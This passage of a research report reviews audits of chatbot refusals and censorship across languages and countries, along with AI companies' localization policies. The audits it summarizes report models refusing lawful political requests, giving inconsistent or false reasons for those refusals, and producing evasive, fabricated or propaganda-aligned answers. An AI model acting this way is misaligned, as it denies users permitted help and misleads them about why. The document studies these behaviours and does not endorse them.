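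Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with other assessments more than 90% of the time, but it missed long refusals and most evasive answers. To catch some of these, they also counted answers that were completely inaccurate because they lacked the key facts. One Chinese model described the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and praised the government's lawful management of the internet.

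DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in this test. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at around 8%, did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5. The measure doesn't distinguish deliberate fabrication from ordinary error, and it would miss answers that give the key facts but omit the damaging ones.

Pan and Xu, like Lipphardt and colleagues, queried the models through APIs. In manual tests, they saw restrictions that API queries don't capture, such as Ernie Bot ending a conversation and erasing it from the user's history.

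### Newer Chinese models

Some later models show a larger language gap. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with about 7% in English and a minimal share in Spanish and Arabic. Chinese AI companies may concentrate their political training and testing on Chinese, so that the restrictions carry over only partly to other languages.

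CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a research institute in Slovakia, put the same political questions about many countries to four Chinese models in English and Mandarin. It counted answers in which Chinese government positions or other material about China displaced much of what the user had asked for. On the ten most sensitive topics, the results were:

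| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Such answers are evasive because the user asks about one country and gets statements about another. Qwen's result shows that Chinese models do not all behave worse in Chinese. All four developers work under the same national rules, so the differences between their models must come partly from how each company trains or runs its model.

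The exact figures are uncertain. CEIAS asked each question once and had Claude score the answers. It ran the Mandarin test almost four weeks after the English one, through a service that can send requests for the same model to different hosts. A change of host or system prompt could explain part of a gap between the two tests, though it probably doesn't explain GLM-5's rise from 8% to 62%.

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* reports how DeepSeek answered a question about Estonia's withdrawal from the "16+1" format, a forum for cooperation between China and countries in central and eastern Europe. DeepSeek explained Estonia's reasons when asked in English but gave no explanation when asked in Chinese.

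### Russian prompts and the war in Ukraine

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 replies were refusals, but two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian.

If a model returns exactly the same words to many different questions, as GigaChat and YandexGPT both did, a filter has probably replaced its reply with a prepared message. When that message appears mostly in the developer's own language, it suggests a deliberate rule for a domestic audience more than missing knowledge. Any such rule seems to depend on language, but the study did not test whether a Russian speaker in Riga would get the same message as one in Moscow. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which Russian law doesn't readily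 explain.

Other models' refusals had no such link to the developer's home country. Claude and GPT-4o refused most in Chinese, while Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic. Some of the replies counted as refusals only said that the model didn't know the person, so uneven training across languages is a likely cause of these differences.

Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out praise or an accusation that at least 80% of the models had included. This avoids relying on one person's view of what matters. However, most of the models were Western, shorter answers include less, and an omission that most models share isn't counted.

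Yandex's voice assistant Alice appears to have changed its behavior over time. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports a complaint by Valery Fadeyev, head of Russia's presidential human rights council, that Alice and a rival assistant would not discuss the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the killings of civilians in Bucha, although ChatGPT would.

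By January 2026, Alice did answer such questions, at least in Russian. *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, by Samokhodskyi, describes a test of leading chatbots on Russian disinformation that asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In an article for The Kyiv Independent, Samokhodskyi writes that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the questions in English. Euronews (2026) reports that it also refused questions in Ukrainian. The test had only seven questions, so 86% is six questions.

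Even so, refusing to answer in one language and repeating official claims in another looks more like a decision by the company than an unintended result of training. Alice may be weaker in English than in Russian, but that would not normally make it refuse these questions in particular. Samokhodskyi says the method is not meant to prove intent.

DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian in the same audit but endorsed Kremlin claims in several of its Russian answers, according to CEPA, an American policy institute. A Chinese company has no obvious duty to give Russian speakers the Russian government's account. The simpler explanation is the Russian text in the training data. Training data is also the simpler explanation for the differences that Ahmed and colleagues found between two scripts of Chinese.

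Adapting a model to a country's language doesn't necessarily give it that country's political outlook. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma, including a Ukrainian one called Lapa. On ten questions about Russian disinformation, Lapa supported the factual, pro-Ukrainian position less than the models did on average. The shortfall averaged 9.5 points per question in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian. The Russian-adapted model supported that position more than average.

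In the most recent large test, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), three models from 2026 (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) rated their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times each in 112 languages. The score was average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so -100 would be completely pro-Ukrainian. The models favored Ukraine in every language, but the score was -70.5 in Ukrainian and -45.0 in Russian. In Mandarin it was -42.7, slightly less pro-Ukrainian than in Russian.

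Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages. Countries with relatively pro-Russian scores tended to have more favorable public opinion of Russia and to support Ukraine less in UN votes. He suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but he did not trace it there.

A model that understands a language poorly may give less decided ratings, which look like sympathy for Russia on this scale. This may explain why the score closest to zero, -27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. Poor understanding could also affect the scores in Lao and Dhivehi, but it is unlikely to affect those in Russian or Mandarin, since models are trained on a great deal of text in both. The test measures agreement, so it doesn't show whether speakers of any language get fewer facts.

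### Arabic, Persian and Turkish

In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa would answer 864 survey questions about values. They scored the answers against real surveys, where 1 is a perfect match with a country's average response. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the score by 0.05 on average, and nearly every model did worse, including models built for Arabic.

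The model refused less often in the local language than in English when told to imagine being, say, an Iranian, but more often when asked how an average Iranian would respond. A rule against a subject should not depend on that choice of wording. Zahraei and colleagues think that safety training mostly in English leaves models less able to judge what is risky in other languages, though they can't separate this effect from generally weaker ability in those languages.

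The models also distinguished less between countries when prompted in Arabic. They gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English, even though the prompt named the country. An Arabic speaker in Tunis may therefore get the same answer as one in Riyadh, which makes such answers a poor basis for applying national law.

The surveys concern opinions, so they don't test whether a model will describe a banned book or a protest. A Persian test in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) is closer to ordinary use, although it covered safety in general. One of the two models tested answered Persian prompts in English 35% of the time. Both sometimes produced incoherent text, and their tone was generally less assertive than in English.

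In one case, a reply in Persian to a prompt about creating malware gave only general information about software development. The model may have misunderstood the request, though an auditor could also read the reply as evasion or a sensible safety response. A vague Persian answer about a political prisoner is just as hard to interpret unless the auditor also checks how well the model answers harmless questions of similar difficulty in Persian.

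### Country rules or uneven training

If a company applies a rule for one country, answers should change only on subjects that the country restricts, and only for users who appear to be there. The change should occur in every language, or at least in every language the company has covered. If the cause is uneven training across languages, answers should vary with the language of the prompt wherever the user is, including on subjects that no government restricts.

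By these standards, geo-blocking is the only clear response to user location in these audits. The difference between hosted and local DeepSeek fits a deliberate restriction, but one that doesn't depend on the user's location. The Russian models' prepared refusals and Alice's change of behavior between languages also look deliberate, and language appears to trigger them. The results in Zulu and Persian and DeepSeek's pro-Kremlin answers in Russian fit uneven training much better than deliberate restriction.

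Two causes could contribute to the gap between Chinese and English in Chinese models. Chinese training text contains more official material, and developers have reason to train and test their models most carefully in the language that Chinese regulators use. Pan and Xu's less sensitive questions help to rule out general weakness, but they can't be used to measure how much of the remaining gap each cause explains.

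A better test of location would use matching consumer accounts and real internet connections in two countries, with the same version of a chatbot at the same time. Researchers would ask identical questions dozens of times, in the local language and in English, along with harmless questions about the same country. If the chatbot evaded questions about the Thai monarchy only in Bangkok, in both languages, but answered questions about Thai geography normally, the likely cause would be a rule for users in Thailand. If it evaded them only in Thai, and equally in Bangkok and Melbourne, the cause would have to be its training or a rule based on language.

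## Refusals about restrictive countries, wherever the user is

Researchers can also keep the user's language and location the same and change only the subject country. Suppose someone in Brisbane asks in English for a satirical poem about the British king and gets one, then asks for one about the Thai king and gets a refusal. Language and location can't explain the difference. Australian law permits both poems, so if the model refused because of Thai law, it was over-complying.

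### Ten models and ten countries

The Oversight Board ran a test of this kind in March 2026. It chose five countries that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each country it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution such as the House of Lords or the Chinese Communist Party, and the government in general.

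The Board then sent seven requests about each target to ten models from six developers, five times each. One request was for a protest flyer and another for a satirical limerick, both critical of the target. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, or whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The sixth asked for an argument justifying violence against the target, and the seventh for a limerick depicting or endorsing it. After 476 technical failures, 13,524 responses remained. An automatic classifier sorted them into refusals and fulfilled requests, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

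All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. The Board accessed the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with the optional safety filters switched off. It did not test consumer chatbots, which may be stricter or more permissive than the models behind them. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and one of the ten models was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

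The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries and 14% of those about permissive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent*, a legal commentary (Calvert, 2026), gives the rate for China alone as 45%. The difference between restrictive and permissive countries is very unlikely to be due to chance. After allowing for variation between models, countries and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for a restrictive country. Because this estimate is based on only ten countries, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27.

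The flyer result is harder to interpret because the request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. Nothing indicated that the user was in Australia, and the wording gave some reason to think that the flyer was for use in, say, Bangkok. The Board warns that people planning a protest in Brisbane about events in China or Saudi Arabia might get less help from these models. That is a reasonable inference, but none of the prompts described such a protest. The limerick request mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer request.

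### Differences between models

The averages conceal large differences between models, including models from the same company.

| Model | Refusals about restrictive countries | Refusals about permissive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
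| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These rates cover only flyers and limericks. The Board refers to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "Claude Sonnet 4" and to Claude Opus 4.1 as "Claude Opus 4".

GPT-5.2 was fairly cautious about political criticism but treated the two groups of countries almost the same. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote everything the Board asked for in this category, but Gemini 3 Pro refused almost a third of the requests about restrictive countries. Since Gemini 3 Flash refused none of them, a legal duty that applied to all of Google's models did not cause those refusals.

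The refusals follow the law only loosely, as the requests for flyers about named leaders show. The table gives the number of refusals out of five attempts.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
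| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (United Kingdom) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five flyers about King Sihamoni of Cambodia. Both wrote all five about Erdoğan, although insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. A model that had learned to apply each country's speech law should have been cautious about him too. With five attempts per leader, a difference of one or two refusals could easily be due to chance, but a difference of five is unlikely to be.

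Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern either. It has strong protections for free speech, but models refused requests about it at the fifth-highest rate of the ten countries, above the rate for one of the restrictive ones. The anomaly was largest in Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive countries. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% and 47.5%, respectively. The Board's Taiwan figures for several other models conflict with the overall rates it reports for them, so it is unclear how widespread the anomaly is.

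Taiwanese law can't be the reason for these refusals. The models may treat any subject related to the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive, or they may have learned from text that reflects the Chinese government's objections to Taiwan's leaders. The Board did not test either possibility.

### The reasons models give

Many refusals came without a reason. Llama 4 Maverick often just replied that it couldn't help. When models gave reasons, these often conflicted with how the same model responded to requests about other leaders.

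Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused to make a flyer about Erdoğan, saying it could not create protest materials about world leaders and that this "applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Gemini 3 Pro cited a similar rule when it refused a flyer about Xi. Yet both models made every flyer about Trump and King Charles. According to the Board, every model except Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast sometimes claimed it could not target particular leaders but at other times did target them, mostly for permissive countries.

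Legal reasons are harder to assess, because a model can describe a law correctly even if that law did not cause the refusal. In one reply, Llama 4 Maverick correctly noted that criticizing leaders can be illegal in China. DeepSeek-V3 warned that a flyer about the Saudi government could violate Saudi law and might breach international norms against interfering in sovereign states. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning text, which a model generates before its answer, mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté in response to almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the flyers, although it had probably learned about the same laws.

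Someone given a false reason for a refusal may never suspect that the country they asked about mattered. A user told that the model avoids criticizing any political leader would have to request a flyer about a different leader to find out that this is untrue. This is one reason the Board wants companies to give users accurate notices of legal restrictions. It also means that researchers can't measure a law's influence on models by counting how often it appears in their answers.

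### Opinions and violence

The gap did not appear in the other five requests. Models refused 41% of the requests for opinions about each group of countries. They refused 92% of the violent requests about restrictive countries and 94% of those about permissive ones. The violent requests are a weak test, because most models refused nearly all of them, which left little room for a gap. Grok 4 Fast, one of the few that refused less often, refused 89% of the violent requests about restrictive countries and 61% of those about permissive ones.

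The result for opinions is more informative, because models that generally avoided discussing restrictive governments should also have been less willing to give opinions about them. How often a model gave opinions at all seems to depend more on its developer's approach to political neutrality. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer but was one of the models most reluctant to give an opinion.

The opinions themselves did differ between permissive and restrictive countries. Models were more likely to recommend supporting a government in a permissive country, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against one in a restrictive country. Llama 4 Maverick did both. Whenever it answered whether to support a restrictive government, it advised against doing so, usually citing human rights. Yet it also said there were no good reasons to protest against leaders or institutions in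 each of the five restrictive countries.

Concern about danger could explain that apparent contradiction. Of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive countries, 57% came with reasoning text that mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive countries. Reasoning text does not reliably show why a model gave an answer, but the difference is large. At least part of the time, the models were probably answering whether it is wise to protest, when the user had asked whether there was anything to protest about.

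The two DeepSeek models also advised against every protest aimed at the Chinese authorities, but they were more favorable to those authorities in general. DeepSeek-V3's answers favored them all 60 times, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 84% of the time, compared with 2% for Turkey's authorities. The developer's home country is a more likely influence on these models than the strictness of the subject country's law.

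### Changing only the place

The Board's ten countries differ in many ways besides their speech laws. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by writing requests that were identical except for the places and government they mentioned. One set, about a new minimum-wage policy, named Guangzhou and Wuhan in one version, Lyon and Marseille in another, and the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale in a third.

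The set covered 18 policies, from pension reform to rules for online speech. For each policy, the user either supported or opposed the government and wanted help either organizing other people or working alone. Repeating these combinations for three places produced 216 political requests, all for lawful, nonviolent activity. The researchers sent them in English to four Chinese models, four American models and two small open-weight models.

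| Models | Requests about China | Requests about a foreign democracy | Requests about a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% refused | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% refused | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open-weight: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 36.8% refused | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The fictional places serve as a control. If models were just cautious about any request that named a specific town, they should have refused requests about Riverton as often as those about Guangzhou. Kimi provided a practical plan when asked for help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

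Doubao raises the Chinese models' average refusal rate for requests about foreign democracies. It refused 61.1% of these requests, while the other three Chinese models refused between 11% and 13%. All four refused far more often when the request concerned China. The American models as a group did too, so pressure from Chinese regulators on Chinese companies can't be the whole explanation.

The experiment gives good evidence that naming China makes refusal more likely, but it has two limits. All the real foreign countries were democracies, so it can't show whether the models would treat Thailand or Turkey like China. The user's apparent location also changed with the subject country, much as it did in the Board's flyer requests, because the prompts came from "an ordinary citizen" planning an activity in the named city. Someone organizing a petition in Guangzhou, for example, is presumably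 there.

### Organizing and criticizing

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together, whatever the posts' politics. Liu and colleagues tested whether models make a similar distinction. Half of their requests were for help organizing a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting. The rest were for help with work a person could do alone, such as researching and writing an opinion piece.

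The Chinese models refused 59.7% of the requests to organize and 32.6% of the requests for solo work. The user's politics had a smaller effect:

| Chinese models | Solo work | Organizing |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 23.6% refused | 53.7% refused |
| Opposing the government | 41.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

These models were therefore less willing to help organize people in support of a government than to help one person write against it. Organizing in itself did not cause most of this effect. For nonpolitical activities such as a charity book drive, organizing and solo work differed by only 8 points, although that figure comes from 12 prompts.

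Even so, the Chinese models refused many more solo critics than the earlier research would predict. To check whether the models had missed the distinction, the researchers asked them, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the solo requests as not involving organizing, so they could recognize the distinction but did not consistently act on it.

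The American models refused 15.0% of the requests to organize and 0.5% of the requests for solo work. Because nearly all their refusals concerned China, these figures imply refusal rates there of about 45% for organizing and about 1% for solo work. The user's politics also had a larger effect on their refusals. They refused about two-thirds of the requests to organize opposition in China and just under a quarter of those to organize support.

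In Pan and Xu's tests, American models also rarely refused simple questions about Chinese politics. The user in Bangkok wanted a factual account of other people's criticisms. Neither the Board nor Liu and colleagues asked models for one, so refusals to produce a flyer or plan a strike are weak evidence that a model would withhold such an account.

### The same requests in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models, organizing had an effect of 29.2 percentage points, close to the 27.1 in English. But the gap in refusals between China and foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to about 18.

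This was partly because the models also withheld help less obviously, by deflecting or heavily qualifying their answers. They did so in 23.0% of replies in Chinese and 2.2% in English. Many of these replies still gave some of the requested help, since the researchers coded a bare referral to official channels as a refusal. Counting all of them as failures to help, along with the refusals, widens the gap between China and foreign democracies to about 32 points. An audit that counts only refusals would therefore overstate how helpful Chinese models are in Chinese.

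Even the larger figure is only about half the English gap. This may be because a prompt in Chinese already suggests a user in China, so changing Guangzhou to Lyon makes less difference. The researchers did not test this explanation, and their coding of the Chinese replies is still preliminary.

### Possible causes

At least five causes could produce refusals like these, and each predicts something different.

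| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training text | Models avoid leaders whom that text associates with prosecution, and models trained on similar text behave alike |
| General caution about protests | Models refuse at similar rates for every country |
| Concern for the user's safety | Models refuse when organizers could face arrest, but help if the user is clearly somewhere safe |
| Risk to the company | Models protect governments that can punish the company or close a market to it |
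| Deliberate rules | Models refuse particular subjects consistently, often in fixed wording |

Training text could explain why Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick refused requests for flyers about the Thai king but not for flyers about Erdoğan. English-language writing on the Thai monarchy often mentions lèse-majesté, while criticism of Erdoğan is common in English. This explanation works less well for the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which Google probably trained on similar text. The Board suspects that training text creates relatively weak associations and that the more consistent refusals come from post-training.

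*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that the machine learning researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré suggests developers avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as independent voices. That could make answers less favorable to governments, but it would do little to reduce refusals that come from post-training.

GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for both groups of countries, which is consistent with general caution. General caution may also explain part of the difference between developers. In a separate test with harmful requests, Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence that Chinese models were stricter about politics in particular. But general caution can't explain why a model would help with a petition in Lyon and refuse to help with the same one in Guangzhou.

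Concern for the user's safety is the explanation that best fits the American models' results. They refused to help organize opposition in China much more often than they refused to help organize support, and they almost never refused solo work. If that explanation is right, the refusals are meant to protect a person who seems to be in danger, not to enforce a foreign law. A warning would serve that purpose better than a refusal because it would let users judge the risk themselves. But safety is a poor explanation for the results on Taiwan, where people can protest freely.

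Risk to the company gives Chinese developers a strong motive for such refusals, because the national standard tests a model's raw output, wherever its users are. That risk explains Anthropic's refusals about Xi less well. Anthropic's model did not respond when Lipphardt and colleagues connected from China, so the company apparently had little business there to protect. A broader legal worry may still explain Anthropic's refusals, because all six developers in the Board's test tell users not to break local laws, and a model trained to uphold that policy might refuse anything that seems illegal somewhere.

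The best evidence for a deliberate rule comes from Doubao. In the classification task, it only had to label each request, but it refused 61 of 72 times when the request was for political organizing in China. It refused once for solo work in China and never for a request about another place or a nonpolitical event. Its refusals were stock replies, which is what a filter or a narrowly trained rule would produce. The American models gave varied and contradictory reasons, which look less like the result of a written rule, although post-training can teach a rule imperfectly.

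Several of these causes may operate together. For example, a company that fears a regulator may write a rule and then use post-training to apply it.

### What would settle the question

Neither study can determine the cause, because both observed only what the models produced. The Board compared countries that differ in wealth, political system and coverage in English, as well as in law. Liu and colleagues can show that naming China affects the output, but not which of a model's many associations with China is responsible. Evidence of intent would have to come from the developers' training examples, internal instructions and records of government requests.

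The developers have offered no explanation. Tang reports that several AI companies did not immediately reply to questions about the Board's findings in July. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that in August Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not respond. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects, without any deliberate censorship.

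Evidence about newer models is limited. Three of Liu and colleagues' American models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) are more recent than the ones the Board tested. But the researchers report only a combined rate for the American group, which also includes the much older GPT-4o, so the 22.9% doesn't show which models refused. Their requests also differed from the Board's, so comparing the results can't show whether American models are improving.

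Outside researchers could still rule out some explanations. They could tell the model that both the user and the protest are in Brisbane, then ask for a flyer about the Thai king. If the model had refused because of the risk to the user, it should now help, but if it was following a rule against criticizing the king, it should still refuse. They could also invent a kingdom with a lèse-majesté law and ask for a flyer about its ruler. A refusal would suggest that the model was responding to the law, since no training text could have taught it to avoid that king.

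## What AI companies do: withdrawal, uniform rules, country rules and national versions

Outside tests can rarely show whether a company meant its chatbot to refuse, but some decisions are public because the company announced them or users noticed the effects. A company can keep its service out of a country, apply one policy everywhere, restrict certain answers in certain countries, or build a separate version with a government or a local partner. It can also have its chatbot answer in full and add a warning about the law.

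### Staying out of a country

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve. Neither list has included mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Both have included Thailand, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, so harsh speech laws alone evidently don't keep a country off the lists. American sanctions probably explain much of the policy on Iran and North Korea. In mainland China, a public chatbot must pass a security assessment, which an American company could hardly pass without censoring its model. Hong Kong is also missing from both lists, although China's rules on generative AI don't apply there.

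A company can start enforcing such a list long after publishing it. Until mid-2024, many developers in China used OpenAI's models through its API, even though China was not on the list. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking that traffic, and Chinese AI companies offered to help the developers switch to Chinese models. Those models have to satisfy Chinese regulators, so the block probably left some users with more political censorship than before.

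In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by businesses from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. The Singapore office of a Chinese company can lose access under this rule even if everyone there writes in English. Anthropic gave legal, regulatory and security reasons, so the rule was not a response to restrictions on information, but it limits what those employees can ask in the same way.

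Someone in an unsupported country can try a VPN, but OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts used outside its supported countries. They can also buy access through a reseller, but this lets the reseller see their questions.

Withdrawal spares a company from building a government's restrictions into its product. Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until March 2010, when it stopped censoring and redirected visitors to its Hong Kong site. Chinese users gained little, because the state's filters interrupted many searches on that site and most people already used Baidu.

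### One policy everywhere

In March 2024, Google announced in a post about India's coming election that Gemini would not answer certain election questions, and it applied the same restriction worldwide. Users who asked about Joe Biden or Donald Trump got a suggestion to try Google Search. The announcement came weeks after the dispute over Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi, but Google had already promised a similar limit for the American election in December 2023.

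Such a policy is easy to run, since the service doesn't need to know where its users are. No government can complain that Gemini treated its leader worse than another country's. But the policy also restricts people whose governments didn't ask for it. A voter in Canada could not use Gemini to find out who was standing for office, although no Canadian law restricts that information.

A uniform policy can also be permissive. The company gives the same full answer everywhere until a government forces it to stop, so the user in Bangkok gets the list of criticisms. Thailand could then block the whole service, and users who don't know the law might repeat the answer publicly.

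### Country rules on a global product

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 after it produced sexualized images of real people. X then announced that Grok would no longer generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear for users in countries where such images are illegal. This shows that a company can switch off one function of a chatbot only in certain countries. The restriction is not a precedent for censoring political information, because it protects the people in the pictures.

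A country rule that works properly restricts users less than withdrawal or a worldwide ban, because it affects one subject in one place. But these rules sometimes affect users in other countries. Microsoft runs a censored version of its search engine Bing in China. In June 2021, on the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, Bing's image search returned nothing for "tank man" even to users in the United States and Britain. Microsoft blamed human error. A year later the research group Citizen Lab found that Bing's search suggestions for users in North America were omitting names that are politically sensitive in China.

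Country rules also give users a reason to leave a company's chatbot. Albergotti (2026) points out in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that people in countries with strict censorship may switch to open-source chatbots that run on their own devices. That option suits people with good hardware and some technical skill, and it helps only if the open model doesn't have its own restrictions.

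### OpenAI's localization policy

OpenAI has made unusually specific promises about country rules. Its policy of 6 February 2026 covers products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI writes that localization may affect language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance ...". The policy also requires each response that omits something for legal reasons to state the type of information omitted and the reason.

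OpenAI also promises in the policy to identify any information it adds. This matters because a chatbot can mislead by adding material as well as by omitting it. If a government required every answer about its elections to include an official statement, users could at least see which part came from that requirement.

These promises build on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In a short list of "red-line principles" in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) says that localization should never override any principle above the level of "guideline", the weakest of the document's five levels of authority. The list makes an exception in brackets, "except as it relates to legal compliance", which the February policy omits when it restates the principle. Under the Spec, therefore, a law can change the substance of an answer, and OpenAI should protect the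 user by disclosing the change.

The Spec is vaguer than the February policy about that disclosure. It commits OpenAI to transparency when the company adapts a model "in significant ways", for example because of local laws, and especially when the change could affect fundamental human rights. It doesn't require a notice in each response or specify what a notice should contain.

Both documents limit these commitments to OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages API developers and organizations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but does not require them to. It says the principles may not make sense in every case and people can always use the consumer product instead. A Thai bank could therefore have its help desk avoid discussing the monarchy without telling anyone, which is probably harmless, but a ministry could do the same with a public information service.

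OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) made a related promise, committing the company not to use system messages, its form of system prompt, to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. This rules out one way of slanting answers for a particular government.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a way to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The general commitments on localization appear to have survived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the red-line principles unchanged. If the localization commitments did survive, the Spec still contains both the promise of transparency and the exception for legal compliance.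 The more detailed promise of a notice in each response still depends on the February policy.

Another change could affect how models treat local restrictions. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" when it explains the purpose of its highest-level rules, which users and developers cannot override. The 2025 version also mentioned breaking laws. A model has to work out which laws apply, and if it doesn't know where the user is, it may guess from the language or subject of the question.

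Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new Spec also has a section on how to follow social norms. The Spec tells the model to approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. These instructions will conflict on some subjects. In Pakistan, for instance, a factual account of what Ahmadis believe about themselves offends many people.

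OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and it acknowledged the same about the 2025 version. To check the promised notices, outside researchers would need to know which answers OpenAI has restricted and where, which a public list would show.

### The ChatGPT version for the UAE

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, Albergotti reported in the news outlet Semafor that the company was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

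The article combines statements by OpenAI officials with claims from people it doesn't name:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The adapted version is for the use of the UAE's government | OpenAI officials |
| It will accommodate the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The UAE hopes it will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One unnamed person who worked on the project |
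| The global ChatGPT will remain available, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content | Semafor, with no source given |

The claim about the monarchy's political line comes from one person and describes what the customer wanted, so it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The February policy would not allow OpenAI to slant its consumer product this way without at least a legal requirement and a notice. But a version built for a government may not count as a consumer product, in which case those commitments would not apply to it.

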